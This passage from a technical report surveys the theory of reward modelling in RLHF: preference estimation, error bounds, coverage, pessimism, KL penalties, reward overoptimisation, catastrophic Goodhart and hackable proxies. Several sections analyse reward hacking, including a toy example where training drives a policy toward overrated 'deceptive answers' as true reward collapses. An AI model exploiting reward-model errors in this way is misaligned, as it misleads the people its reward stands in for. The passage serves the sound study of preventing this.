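∇loss = −(1 − σ(r(w) − r(l))) · (∇r(w) − ∇r(l))

so a gradient step raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The first factor is the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome. If the model had already given the recorded choice 90%, the factor is 0.1 and the verdict changes little. If the model had given it 10%, the factor is 0.9.

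Suppose the score is a weighted sum of fixed numerical features of the answer, and training adjusts only the weights. The score gap z is then linear in the weights. The loss on each comparison, log(1 + e^(−z)), is convex in z because its second derivative, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), is always positive. A convex function of a linear expression is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions. The total loss is therefore convex in the weights, so every stationary point is a global minimum.

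### A hundred verdicts on one pair

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 73 prefer A. The derivative of the average loss with respect to the score gap is σ(gap) − 0.73, so the share of votes serves as the label. The derivative is zero when the gap is log(73/27), or about 0.99.

With n independent verdicts and a probability p of choosing A, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(n·p(1 − p)), which here is 0.23. A 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.55 to 1.44, or between 63% and 81% of people preferring A. If 292 of 400 people preferred A, the estimate would still be 0.99, but the standard error would halve to 0.11. This calculation assumes that everyone shares one score and that choices of B are noise, which is wrong if two groups of people want different things.

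If all 100 people prefer A, the reward gap has no finite estimate, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. Gradient descent widens the gap more and more slowly, since the slope shrinks along with the loss. After a million steps of size 1, the gap is only about 14. The data justify a lower limit on the gap but no upper limit. With 95% confidence, at least 97% of people prefer A, so the gap is at least 3.5. The theorems below avoid the problem by capping the size of the weights, and the estimate then depends on the cap.

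Lopsided pairs also need more data when the estimate is finite. If the true gap is 5, p is 99.3% and p(1 − p) falls from 0.197 to 0.0066, so reaching a standard error of 0.23 takes about 3,000 verdicts instead of 100.

### Which scores can comparisons determine?

Comparisons determine only the differences between scores. If people compare only answers to the same prompt, adding a constant to every score for that prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. The constant doesn't affect the optimal policy under the KL-regularised objective, because it cancels when the policy's probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. But the scores then cannot be used to compare the quality of answers to different prompts.

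Comparisons may not determine even the differences between rewards. Suppose people compare A with B, and C with D, but never compare answers across the two pairs. Raising the rewards of A and B by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the gap between the two pairs could be anything. If five people then compare B with C and all prefer B, the comparisons connect all four answers, but the estimated gap between B and C is infinite. If a sixth person prefers C, the estimate becomes log 5, or about 1.6.

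In general, when every answer has its own score, a finite estimate exists only if, however we divide the answers into two groups, each group contains an answer that somebody preferred to an answer in the other. If nobody preferred any answer in the first group to one in the second, we could raise all the second group's scores by the same amount, without limit, and never increase the loss.

Typical reward-modelling data fall far short of this condition. Sun and colleagues contrast them with data from a chatbot arena, where people compare answers from competing chatbots. In one arena, 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each answer usually appears in only one comparison, so N answers yield N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For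 40,000 answers, that is about 420,000, ignoring constant factors, but only 20,000 are available.

Reward models work because they compute every score from features of the prompt and answer, rather than estimating each score separately. A verdict on one pair therefore also affects the scores of similar answers. How well the data determine the scores depends on which features differ between the compared answers.

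### An error bound that depends on coverage

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, make this precise for linear scores. They assume that the Bradley–Terry model is correct, that the true score is a weighted sum of d known features, and that the weights have length at most B. For a language model, the features would be the output of the network with its last layer removed. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weights fitted to n comparisons satisfy

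‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖_Σ ≤ C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) )

where θ̂ stands for the fitted weights, θ⋆ for the true ones and C for an unspecified constant. The left-hand side measures the error in an unusual way. For every pair in the data, take the difference between the estimated score gap and the true one, then compute the root mean square of these differences. The theorem therefore bounds the error on the pairs that people compared. Halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons, and doubling the number of features takes roughly twice as many.

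For other pairs, the possible error depends on coverage. Suppose the features are accuracy and length, and people always compared answers of equal length. The data then can't determine the weight on length, because every value fits equally well. The model could score a much longer answer far too high or far too low without violating the bound. If 1% of the pairs differ in length by one unit, independently of accuracy, the bound allows the weight on length to be wrong by up to ten times the root mean square error. Reducing that limit to the original root mean square error takes 100 times as much data. Zhu and colleagues prove that when coverage is poor, a policy that picks the answer with the highest fitted score can perform badly however many comparisons there are.

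The constant γ reflects the difficulty with lopsided pairs. It equals 1/(2 + e^(LB) + e^(−LB)), which is p(1 − p) for a score gap of LB, where L is the greatest length of the feature vector. When LB rises from 1 to 5, the bound requires about 870 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy. This is pessimistic, since the standard-error formula for a single pair requires only 30 times as many, but that number still grows exponentially with LB too.

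Annotators often rank several answers at once. The Plackett–Luce model naturally extends Bradley–Terry to these rankings. It assumes the annotator first picks the best answer, choosing each with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the answer's score, then picks the best of the rest in the same way until all are ranked. The developers of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, instead split each ranking into pairs, so that a ranking of four answers yields six comparisons. Because these come from one person's ranking, they carry less information than six independent comparisons. Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods recover the scores under the same coverage conditions, and that using the whole ranking gives estimates with lower variance in large samples.

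### How fast does gradient descent fit the scores?

In the example of 73 votes out of 100, the loss has a curvature of 0.197 at its minimum. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 therefore reduces a small error by about 20% per step, or tenfold about every ten steps. This is called linear convergence because the error shrinks by at least a fixed fraction each step. If the true gap were 5, the curvature would be 0.0066 and a tenfold reduction would take about 350 steps.

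*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) claims linear convergence for linear scores with any number of features. After each gradient step, the algorithm shrinks the weights back to length F if they are longer. By the paper's theorem, the squared error after t steps, measured over the compared pairs as before, is at most a constant times (1 − 1/n)^t. In the detailed version of the bound, the fraction removed at each step is 1/n times a constant that falls roughly like e^(−8F). Raising F from 1 to 2 therefore multiplies the number of steps needed to guarantee a given error by about 2,700.

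Their proof has a gap, however. It relies on the gradient being bounded away from zero everywhere in the allowed region, but the gradient is zero at any minimum inside that region, such as the 0.99 in the example.

A different argument from convexity still gives a linear rate. If training starts with all weights at zero, the weights move only in directions that the data cover. In those directions, the curvature is at least p(1 − p), evaluated at the largest allowed score gap, times the coverage of the least-covered direction, so standard results for strongly convex losses apply. The rate depends on this coverage rather than directly on n. The constant is still exponential in F, though much less severe. Raising F from 1 to 2 reduces the minimum curvature about sixfold.

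All these results assume that some set of weights gives the true scores. If the model is misspecified, so that even the best weights are wrong by up to ε on some answers, Nika and colleagues add 2ε to their bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one, and collecting more comparisons does not reduce this term.

### What changes with a large neural network

The linear theory applies if developers freeze a language model and train only its last layer. In practice they usually train the whole network, as Zhu and colleagues note of InstructGPT. The features then change during training, and the loss is no longer convex in the parameters. The proof that every stationary point is a global optimum no longer applies, nor do the linear convergence rate and the error bound for the weights. For optimisation, only the general result that SGD comes near a stationary point still holds.

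Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a neural reward model built on fixed features predicts preference probabilities close to the true ones, and score gaps close to the true gaps for most pairs. The theorem assumes that the true reward is smooth, that preference probabilities are rarely close to 0 or 1, and that the network's weights are sparse and bounded. It also assumes that training gets close to the lowest possible loss, but no general theorem guarantees that gradient descent will do this for such networks.

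The error bound for the probabilities also shrinks very slowly when there are many features. Ignoring logarithms, it falls like n to the power −(1 + α)b/((1 + α)b + d), where b measures how smooth the reward is, α measures how rarely the probabilities are extreme, and d is the number of features. With b = 2, α = 1 and d = 1,000, halving the bound would take about 10⁷⁵ times as much data. The theorem shows that the method is consistent in principle, but developers cannot use it to decide how many comparisons to buy.

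Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) also consider classical generalisation bounds mostly too loose to be useful for deep networks. In *Reward Generalization in RLHF*, they instead model how information spreads between related answers. Their model predicts that comparing answers that share opening passages, like branches of a tree, can reduce uncertainty about rewards by a factor of up to the order of log n / log log n. On three language tasks, this method achieved an average win rate of 65% against baseline methods. The prediction depends on assumptions about how strongly a network links similar answers, but the tests suggest that which answers are compared can matter, as well as how many.

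One guarantee holds for a network of any size, and it comes from testing the finished model on comparisons held out of training. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the measured accuracy, as it does with fixed labels. The bound applies only to new verdicts from the same source on the same kinds of pairs.

### Getting only the order right

Sun and colleagues argue that recovering the size of the gaps is often unnecessary. A reward model is order-consistent if it ranks every pair as the true reward does. Its scores may be spaced differently from the true ones, but it still identifies the best answer in best-of-N sampling, where a model generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

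The usual reinforcement learning step depends on more than the order of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the order unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving the KL penalty β. Razin and colleagues' compressed reward model ordered responses perfectly, but training with it was slow.

The true order is also hard to guarantee from noisy verdicts. Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees closely enough with annotators will mostly agree with the true order, but the conditions are demanding. For example, if annotators are right at least 97.3% of the time on practically every pair, a model that matches 99.75% of their verdicts must order at least 75% of pairs correctly. In their experiments, however, they treat annotator error rates of 5% to 38% as realistic, and at those rates no model could match 99.75% of new verdicts.

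The weaker aim allows a simpler method than modelling pairs. Developers can train an ordinary classifier to predict, from one answer alone, whether it won its comparison, and use the classifier's log-odds as the score. Sun and colleagues compared this method with Bradley–Terry in over 12,000 runs, using six language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Existing reward models supplied the verdicts in place of human annotators, and the researchers measured how much best-of-500 sampling improved the answers. The classifiers generally did better, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the verdicts were wrong.

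The simulated annotators chose between answers with the logistic probabilities that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, up to a scale factor, so the model's weaker results cannot be due to a wrong preference model. They may come from limited data or from features that did not capture the true reward. The experiments also don't show which method works better with real people, whose mistakes may follow a different pattern.

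In the same experiments, comparing answers to different prompts improved the results, especially when the answers to each prompt were of similar quality. This is probably because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes about which is better. But when two answers are very unequal, nearly everyone agrees on the better one, so the verdict gives little information about the size of the gap. The best pairs for learning the order may therefore be poor ones for learning the scores. The experiments used simulated annotators, so they don't show whether people can sensibly compare a good recipe with a mediocre legal explanation.

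### Changing how people choose

When people's choices don't fit the assumed model, researchers usually look for a better model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to get people to choose as the model assumes, without changing what they want.

Participants in one study compared short stretches of a vehicle's route through a grid. In one version of the task, each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one and reaching the goal adds 50. Under the most common preference model, people favour the stretch with the higher partial return, which is the sum of its rewards. Under the regret model, they favour the stretch whose decisions were closer to optimal. Suppose one vehicle moves three steps away from the goal and collects three coins, while another moves three steps towards it and collects none. The first has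 the higher partial return, 0 against −3, but it is now six steps further from the goal than the second, so its final total will be three points lower. Someone who follows the regret model therefore prefers the second. Both models use the logistic formula, but the first applies it to partial return and the second to regret, which measures how far the decisions were from optimal.

The researchers taught participants the rewards in advance, so they could check whether an algorithm recovered them from the choices. In the first experiment, with 124 participants, the screen showed some of them the partial return or the regret of each stretch. Their choices fitted the corresponding model significantly better than a control group's did. The rewards learned from their choices also led to near-optimal behaviour more often at almost every sample size. This is mainly a proof of concept, because showing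 these numbers requires already knowing the reward the algorithm is supposed to learn.

A more practical experiment trained people to calculate one of the two quantities themselves, with ten people in each group. Their choices again fitted the intended preference model better. Training people on regret also improved the learned rewards, but the rewards learned after training on partial return led to comparatively poor behaviour. A better fit to the preference model therefore does not guarantee a better reward model.

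When people were trained on one task and then judged another, only the partial-return training carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that participants tired from calculating regret while learning a new task. Changing only the wording of the question also increased conformity to the preference models, but the effect was significant only for some models and settings.

These experiments concern sequences of decisions. The difference between partial return and regret largely disappears when a judge compares single answers from a chatbot. But the experiments show that how well a preference model fits depends partly on how researchers train and question the judges.

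## Does an accurate reward model lead to good outputs?

A reward model can accurately predict people's verdicts on the outputs they judged, and training against it can still produce a policy that gives bad outputs. The model's accuracy is an average over those judged outputs, but training moves the policy towards whatever scores highest, which may be a kind of output people rarely judged.

Suppose one kind of answer makes up 0.1% of the judged data, and the reward model overrates it by 10 points but scores everything else correctly. The average error on that data is 0.01 points. If a policy always gives this kind of answer, the average error on its outputs is 10 points, a thousand times as large. Training is likely to produce such a policy because it favors answers with high scores, and overrating raises the score of this kind of answer.

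### How much can a small error grow?

The growth depends on coverage, meaning how well the judged outputs represent those the policy will produce. Let e be the reward model's error on an output, and let w be the output's probability under the policy divided by its probability in the judged data. The policy's average error is the average of w·e over the judged data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

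|average error under the policy| ≤ C · √(average of e² over the judged data)

where C is the square root of the average of w² over the judged data. This coverage coefficient equals 1 when the two distributions agree and grows as they move apart. If the policy gives answers that never occur in the data, there is no bound at all. C² − 1 is known as the χ² (chi-squared) divergence.

In the example, the root mean square error is √(0.001 × 10²), or 0.316. The policy gives the overrated answer 1,000 times as often as the data contain it, so C is √(0.001 × 1,000²), or 31.6. The product is 10, which equals the policy's average error, so the inequality cannot be improved in general. A policy that gives the overrated answer 10% of the time still has an average error of 1, although its KL divergence from the data is just 0.37.

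*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) applies this inequality to RLHF and shows that C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in answers. Separating these factors can help a developer diagnose a failure, since unfamiliar prompts and a drifted policy need different remedies.

Long answers make coverage much harder, because the ratios for successive tokens multiply. Suppose the judged answers came from the reference model, and the policy differs from it slightly at every token, so that the average squared ratio is 1.05 per token, independently of the others. Over 200 tokens, C² is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, so C is about 130, even though the KL divergence is only about 5. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Tang and colleagues assume, the bound is useless unless the root mean square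 error is below 0.008. This worst case arises only if the reward model's errors are concentrated on the answers that the policy made more common.

### When the best fit keeps choosing a bad answer

An error in a score matters only if it changes which policy training chooses. For a policy chosen because it has the highest average score, we can split the shortfall in true reward into three terms:

true(best) − true(chosen) = [true(best) − score(best)] + [score(best) − score(chosen)] + [score(chosen) − true(chosen)]

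The middle term is never positive, because the chosen policy has the highest score. The other two terms are the amount by which the reward model underrates the best policy and the amount by which it overrates the chosen one. Overrating is the greater danger, because the policy was chosen for its high score.

Zhu and colleagues prove their result about poor coverage with a case of this kind. One prompt has four answers, and the true reward is a weighted sum of two features, with weights −1 and 0.1. (A third feature is zero for every answer and matters only for the limits on the weights.) All but one of the n comparisons are between answers 1 and 2, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining comparison, between answers 2 and 3, is the only evidence about the first feature.

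Answer 3 is better than answer 2 by one point, but under the Bradley–Terry model the judge still prefers answer 2 with probability 27%. When that happens, the best fit gives the first feature the largest weight it can, because nothing in the data contradicts this. With 10,000 comparisons, a typical fit looks like this:

| Answer | Features | True reward | Fitted score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
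| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −1.54 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 | −1.64 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The policy with the highest fitted score always gives answer 1, which is one point worse than answer 4. Yet the fit looks excellent on the data, because the error of 2.36 in the first feature's weight affects only one comparison in 10,000. It adds about 0.024 to the root mean square error.

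Zhu and colleagues state that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, although their proof relies on n being above 500. As n grows, the expected loss approaches 0.27, which is the chance of the misleading verdict times the one-point loss it causes.

The example depends on an unusual sampling plan, in which only one comparison is useful however large the dataset becomes. If a fixed share of the comparisons were between answers 2 and 3, the error would disappear with enough data. The theorem therefore shows that no guarantee can be based on the number of comparisons alone, not that best-fitting reward models usually fail.

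### Ranking by a lower confidence bound

The remedy is pessimism, which means ranking policies by the lowest reward they could plausibly have. In the algorithm that Zhu and colleagues analyse, a developer first finds all the weights that are consistent with the comparisons at a chosen confidence level. The developer then scores each policy by the lowest average reward that any of these weights would give it, and picks the policy with the highest score. Because comparisons determine only differences in reward, the algorithm measures rewards relative to a reference point, such as answer 3.

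The last column of the table illustrates this with a penalty of 3 divided by the square root of the number of relevant comparisons. One comparison bears on the first feature, so answers 1 and 2 lose 3 points. Nearly 10,000 bear on the second, so answer 4 loses only 0.03 and scores highest.

In terms of the three-part split, pessimism removes the danger of overrating. As long as the true weights are among the plausible ones, the chosen policy's pessimistic score cannot exceed its true reward. What remains is the error on the best policy. When the data cover every direction in which the weights can vary, the shortfall is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

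constant · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ) · ‖Σ^(−1/2)(φ⋆ − v)‖

The square root bounds the error in the fitted weights, where d is the number of features and γ is a constant that shrinks for lopsided pairs. In the last factor, φ⋆ is the average feature vector of the best policy's answers, v is the reference point, and Σ measures how much the compared answers differed in each direction.

The coverage condition requires this last factor to stay bounded as the data grow. The comparisons have to cover the answers of the best policy, but not all answers. The factor is about 1 for answer 4 and about √n for answer 1. The theorem also holds with any other policy in place of the best one, so if the data do not cover the best policy, pessimism still does nearly as well as the best policy that they cover well. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, among problems with a given limit on the coverage factor,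 no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

For a large network, nobody can list all the plausible weights. The guarantee also weakens, because the error bound for non-linear rewards contains a term that does not vanish with more data, and Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove it. They suggest approximations, including the usual KL penalty, which keeps the policy near familiar answers. But the KL penalty is a crude form of pessimism, because the penalty for moving towards an unfamiliar answer is the same whether or not the reward model is uncertain about that answer.

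### Reward shift and clipped penalties

The KL penalty introduces another error. Developers estimate it from the log-ratios, log(π/π₀), of sampled answers. A few of these can be extreme, so developers often clip them to between −τ and τ. Clipping reduces noise but changes the objective.

Tang and colleagues bound the gap between the objective that a developer measures, with its learned reward and clipped penalty, and the one the developer wants, with the true reward and exact penalty. For a fixed policy, n prompts and K sampled answers per prompt, the gap is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most the sum of three terms:

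- **Sampling error:** (1 + 2βτ)(√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nK))), where β is the weight of the KL penalty
- **Reward shift:** C times the reward model's root mean square error on its training distribution
- **Clipping error:** β times the average amount by which clipping changes the log-ratio

With 10,000 prompts, four answers each, β = 0.1, τ = 10 and 95% confidence, the sampling error is at most 0.067 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. If the root mean square error is 0.1 and C is 5, the reward shift term is 0.5. More prompts would lower the sampling error bound but not the reward shift term. To reduce that term, developers need a better reward model or judgements on answers closer to the policy's own.

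The clipping error doesn't shrink with more prompts either, so choosing τ means trading noise against bias. In this example, the bound is lowest when clipping affects about 4.4% of the answers, and the optimal share falls as the sample grows. The theorem requires τ to be fixed in advance, so choosing it from the same sample is only a rule of thumb.

Another theorem covers the case where the developer chooses the policy after seeing the results. Picking the best of 100 saved versions of a model, for instance, raises the bound on the sampling error by about half. Both theorems limit how far the measured objective can be from the true one, but neither shows that the chosen policy is good. These limits are usable only if the developer knows two quantities that are hard to obtain: the reward model's error against the true reward, which pairwise verdicts do not directly reveal, and C, which depends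 heavily on rare answers with extreme ratios.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

The overrated answer from the start of this section is enough to produce overoptimisation, in which further training raises the score while lowering the true reward. Suppose the reference model gives three kinds of answer:

- ordinary answers, 50% of the time, with a true reward and a score of 0
- good answers, 49.9% of the time, with a true reward and a score of 1
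- deceptive answers, 0.1% of the time, with a true reward of −8 but a score of 2

The average error is again 0.01. The exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective then gives these results:

| Penalty weight β | KL divergence | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 0.2 | 1.54 | 1.22 | −1.06 |
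| 0.1 | 6.66 | 1.98 | −7.80 |

At first, training mostly replaces ordinary answers with good ones. Once few ordinary answers are left, training raises the score mainly by replacing good answers with deceptive ones. The average score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect this change.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They took 100,000 pairs of answers and always labelled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and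 scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

They used two methods of optimisation: best-of-n sampling, and reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. In both cases, the gold reward first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted these formulas to the change in gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

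Here α and β are fitted constants, and β is unrelated to the penalty weight. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The second formula cannot hold very close to the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

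Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data. They chose the first using best-of-n results with n up to 1,000, then tested it with n up to 60,000, and its predictions held. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models gave better results. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence.

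Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early. It did not raise the gold reward at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. Reinforcement learning also used a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for a similar gain, so a safe limit found for one method can't be carried over to the other.

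Ordinary random error cannot explain the fall. If the score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher score always raises the true reward, but by less than the score rises. If the two variances are equal, the true reward rises half as much as the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different distribution or there is another cause. In the table above, the cause is that the error is larger for one kind of answer, which is also bad.

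### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, and that more data helped after that. But they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They find that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly like

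√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence.

They derive this from a simple model in which the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards. Two separate limits then apply to any method of learning:

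1. Moving the policy by a KL divergence of K can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K).
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and nothing is known about the rest. Even picking the best relevant answer among these gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)) on average.

The second limit rises very slowly. If p is 1%, it is 3.3σ for 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ for a million, so 100 times the data raises the limit by 37%. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons, starting policy and reward model comes within a constant factor of the limits. They conclude that developers should let the KL budget grow in proportion to log M, because a smaller budget wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

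The theory explains why the gains level off, but it explains less well why they reverse. In the proof, the reward model scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons. Its scores are therefore right on average, and a larger KL budget cannot lower the true reward. The true reward can fall only if the reward model has systematic errors, like the one that favoured deceptive answers.

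In the experiments, models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from between 600 and 300,000 verdicts produced by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N could reach for any N. With the smallest model and error-free verdicts, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variance in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M.

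However, a line in plain log M explained 99.0%, so this test hardly distinguishes the proposed square-root formula from log M. The square-root formula fitted significantly better for the two larger models with error-free verdicts, but log M fitted slightly better for the smallest model with noisy verdicts. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that gains grow very slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

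The experiments also leave some practical questions open. The researchers added data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the number of comparisons and the variety of prompts increased together. They found each peak by looking at the gold reward, which a developer cannot do. They did not use human verdicts or train any policies, and instead approximated KL-regularised training by reweighting answers that the reference model had already generated.

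### Light and heavy tails

The protection a KL penalty offers also depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score U as the true reward V plus an error X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, and light-tailed otherwise.

"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the score is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that model. If the true reward is light-tailed, these policies have almost the same average true reward as the reference model, however high their scores. The paper calls this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

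The proof raises the total probability of answers scoring above some threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average score. The resulting KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which that probability increased.

Suppose the probability of a score above x is 1/x³, which is heavy-tailed, and let c be 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives answers scoring above t 1% of the time instead of once in a billion. This raises the average score by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same, but the divergence falls to 0.0003. If the tail is instead exponential, with probability e^(−x), the same construction raises the score by about 10, and the KL divergence is about 10 at either threshold.

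If the score is heavy-tailed, the KL-regularised objective also has no maximum, however large β is, because the normalising sum in the formula for the optimal policy is infinite. Kwa and colleagues add that training won't necessarily find the catastrophic policies, which are one family of high-scoring policies among many.

A more hopeful theorem covers the case where the error X and the true reward V are independent and both light-tailed. If V also has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. This is because the optimal policy multiplies an answer's probability by exp(U/β), which is exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). Because X and V are independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of V, so training raises the true reward as if there were no error. The tails must be thin enough for the optimum to exist at every β, which is true of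 a normal distribution but not an exponential one.

Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a chatbot. The scores for the chatbot's text looked approximately normal. For random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked approximately normal, but it was unclear whether the larger model's did.

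Sampling rarely finds extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that the larger reward model would score as highly as possible. The chatbot was so unlikely to produce the best sequences they found that outputting one of them 1% of the time would add more than 13 to the KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is consistent with light tails, but the search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and two reward models are a small sample.

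The assumption of independence is more doubtful. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the theorem rules out the decline that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the decline probably occurred because the errors depend on the true reward. In the example with deceptive answers, the true reward collapses even though no score is off by more than 10 points, which means the errors have very light tails.

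A reward model's errors may do harm even if they average zero at every level of true reward. Suppose the true reward V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model makes errors only on answers with V between −1 and 1. Selecting for higher and higher scores then yields almost only these mediocre answers.

Capping the score prevents catastrophic Goodhart, because a bounded score cannot be heavy-tailed. But a cap can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, whose real profits are heavy-tailed. A capped reward would give the agent no incentive to account for the size of extreme gains or losses.

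### Is there such a thing as an unhackable proxy?

Skalse et al. (2022) studied whether a reward model can be imperfect but never misleading. They call a proxy (a reward used in place of the true one) hackable if there are two policies such that the first scores higher under the proxy and the second scores higher under the true reward. They proved that if the available policies include an open set, meaning some policy together with every small change to it, then any unhackable proxy either ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does or is constant, which makes it useless for choosing between policies.

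A proxy reward can rank every answer correctly and still rank some policies incorrectly. For example, a prompt might have answers A, B and C with true rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and proxy rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The proxy has the order right, and only B's score is slightly wrong. If the probability of B rises by 10 percentage points, with 5.5 taken from A and 4.5 from C, the average proxy reward rises by 0.006 but the average true reward falls by 0.004. To rank every policy correctly, the proxy must equal the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

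*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) generalises the result. Wherever the gradients of the two rewards are nonzero and point in different directions, some small step raises one reward and lowers the other. This remains true among policies that are close to optimal, and among policies that nearly always choose the same action, so a developer can't avoid the problem by ignoring poor policies.

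Unhackable proxies can exist when the set of policies is finite. If the only options are always giving A, always giving B and always giving C, a proxy that scores A at 1 and the others at 0 is unhackable because it never reverses a preference, even though it gives B and C the same score. Skalse et al. claimed that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

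The 2026 paper corrects this by requiring that the policies do not all lie on one line. For sequences of decisions, a policy's position is given by how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. Suppose three policies give A with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and otherwise give B. Any proxy that distinguishes A from B ranks the policies in this order or the reverse, so it must either agree with the true reward completely or contradict it completely.

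The finite case applies when a developer compares a few finished models, but gradient training moves through a continuum of models. The theorem for open sets does not strictly apply to a language model either, because the model has far fewer parameters than there are possible replies and can't make every small change to its policy. But the argument about gradients still works in the space of parameters. If the gradients of the score and the true reward point in different directions there, some change to the parameters raises the score and lowers the true reward.

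This conclusion is weaker than it may seem, because hackability requires only one bad comparison, however small the loss. For example, the proxy that overrated B by 0.1 is hackable, but training on it to the end still leads to A, the best answer.

### Correlated proxies and the worst case

A graded measure would be more useful, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests correlation as one candidate, following Laidlaw et al. Suppose a developer knows only the correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward over the reference model's answers. Robust optimisation then looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance across all true rewards with that correlation.

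The worst case has an exact formula. Let Z be the rise in the policy's average score, measured in standard deviations of the score under the reference model, and let χ² be the policy's χ² divergence from that model. In standard deviations of the true reward, the change in true reward is at least

ρZ − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − Z²)

To derive this, we split the true reward into a part proportional to the score and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The first part rises by ρZ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far the remainder can fall, and this limit is smallest when the policy changes only in ways that the score accounts for. The true reward is certain to improve if Z/χ is greater than √(1 − ρ²), where χ is the square root of the divergence.

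In the example with deceptive answers, the proxy has a correlation of 0.83 with the true reward, but it can still lead to a true reward of −7.80. The true reward is guaranteed to rise only when Z/χ is above 0.55. This ratio is 0.93 with β = 0.5, so the true reward must rise, but it drops to 0.20 with β = 0.2, and the guarantee no longer holds.

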